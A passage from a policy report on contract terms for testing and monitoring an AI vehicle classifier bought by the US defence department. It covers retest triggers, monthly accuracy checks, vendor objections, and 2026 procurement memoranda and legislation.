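Acceptance under standard fixed-price terms is normally final, apart from hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, unless the contract provides otherwise. The right to demand a new test later therefore has to be in the contract from the start. The manual already requires program managers to set criteria that will trigger operational testing after fielding. For the vehicle classifier, these could be:

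- a change to the model, rescaling step, compression or image processing;
- a new camera, processor or video link;
- use in a region where the launcher base rate is well outside the tested value;
- too many errors in a monthly check of forwarded reports.

For the monthly check, an analyst could review 50 forwarded launcher reports chosen at random, and the unit could suspend forwarding if 7 or more were wrong. A product that was still right 95 percent of the time would trigger a suspension in about 1 month in 80. If accuracy had slipped to 85 percent, the chance of a suspension would be 64 percent in the first month and 87 percent within two months. The analyst will sometimes be unable to tell what an image shows, so the contract should specify how to count those cases.

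A full test for every small update would be too slow. For a security patch, the office can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare their probabilities, as described in Annex D. If no declaration changes and no launcher probability moves by more than, say, 0.005, the earlier result can stand. The comparison needs no answer key, so repeating it doesn't show the vendor which labels were right.

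Retesting larger updates can conflict with current policy. The January memorandum, as Courtney describes it, makes deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion". A program can't collect 12,000 new images per condition in 30 days, but it can keep an unused set ready for the next version. Until that version passes, the unit can run it with forwarding disabled or stay on the old one. Under the manual, testers are expected to support the ability to revert to earlier versions, and Nagy recommends version control for both models and data. But a vendor that licenses a hosted service may retire the old model unless the contract forbids it.

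### Vendors' objections

Saving ten numbers per image costs a vendor almost nothing, and the government supplies the test images. The risk that a good product will fail the test costs more. With two critical conditions, a good product has about a 76 percent chance of meeting the error limit in both within two attempts. Vendors will charge for that risk or decline to bid, so they can fairly object to long lists of critical conditions. The office can address this objection by naming as critical only the conditions in which it needs automatic forwarding.

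**Intellectual property.** Vendors may regard training data, synthetic images and model details as trade secrets. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing acknowledges that some of this information is worth far more than the cost of handing it over. It suggests asking for bids at several levels of data sharing and having testers estimate how much time and money each level would save.

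A calibration test requires less access than vendors may fear, because testers can run the software without seeing its internal parameters. A neutral party can compare lists of flights, sites and vehicles without giving the government a copy of the training images. This arrangement is enough for acceptance, but it makes it harder to find out why a product failed. According to the guidebook, if the government wants diagnostic tools inside a model, the contract has to include those too.

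**Conditions outside the vendor's control.** Reliability contracts offer a good model because their requirements cover only "design-controllable" failures, those the contractor can influence through design, manufacturing or integration. They can exclude failures in government-supplied equipment, errors by maintenance crews and use outside the specification. For the classifier, the vendor is responsible for problems caused by haze within the stated visibility range, but not for those caused by a new type of decoy, a damaged lens or a base rate that the unit entered wrongly. If the monthly check sets off the alarm, forwarding should stop whatever the cause, and the cause should determine who pays for the correction.

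Under the guide's sample wording, a joint board of contractor and government staff decides which failures count. A calibration test can use such a board, as long as the board rules on doubtful images before anyone sees the software's outputs.

### The October 2026 memorandum and pending legislation

The Pentagon's newest contract templates for AI carry out a presidential order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on the memorandum of 20 October that supplies them. They include a form for choosing transparency requirements, instructions telling bidders what documents to submit, and contract wording. Components must comply with the White House directives but may tailor the language.

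The memorandum builds on earlier guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires such terms in new solicitations for language models. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the OMB guidance exempts national security systems managed by the Department of Defense. ExecutiveGov adds that OMB advises agencies not to force vendors to disclose model weights. Vendors of other AI products will probably quote that advice in negotiations.

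None of this sets a calibration requirement, and the vehicle classifier isn't a language model. The presidential order comes closest in saying that models shall "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model could meet that by adding "I may be wrong" to its answers, even if the doubt it expressed didn't match how often it was wrong. The templates are a more useful precedent because they show that the department can issue standard AI wording for solicitations and contracts together. It could do the same for calibration.

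A Senate bill proposed by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report on their security practices, who has access to their models and past "concerning" AI behaviour (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model conduct within seven days.

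The reporting duties that Vincent describes don't cover calibration, and a small vendor of classifiers would fall below the $100 million threshold. A program office could still use the same deadline in its contracts, requiring a vendor to report within seven days of discovering that its classifier's confidence scores have become unreliable.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which is already in force, may matter more. It requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney expects the framework by June 2027. If the department wants a common rule on calibration, the framework is the obvious place for it.
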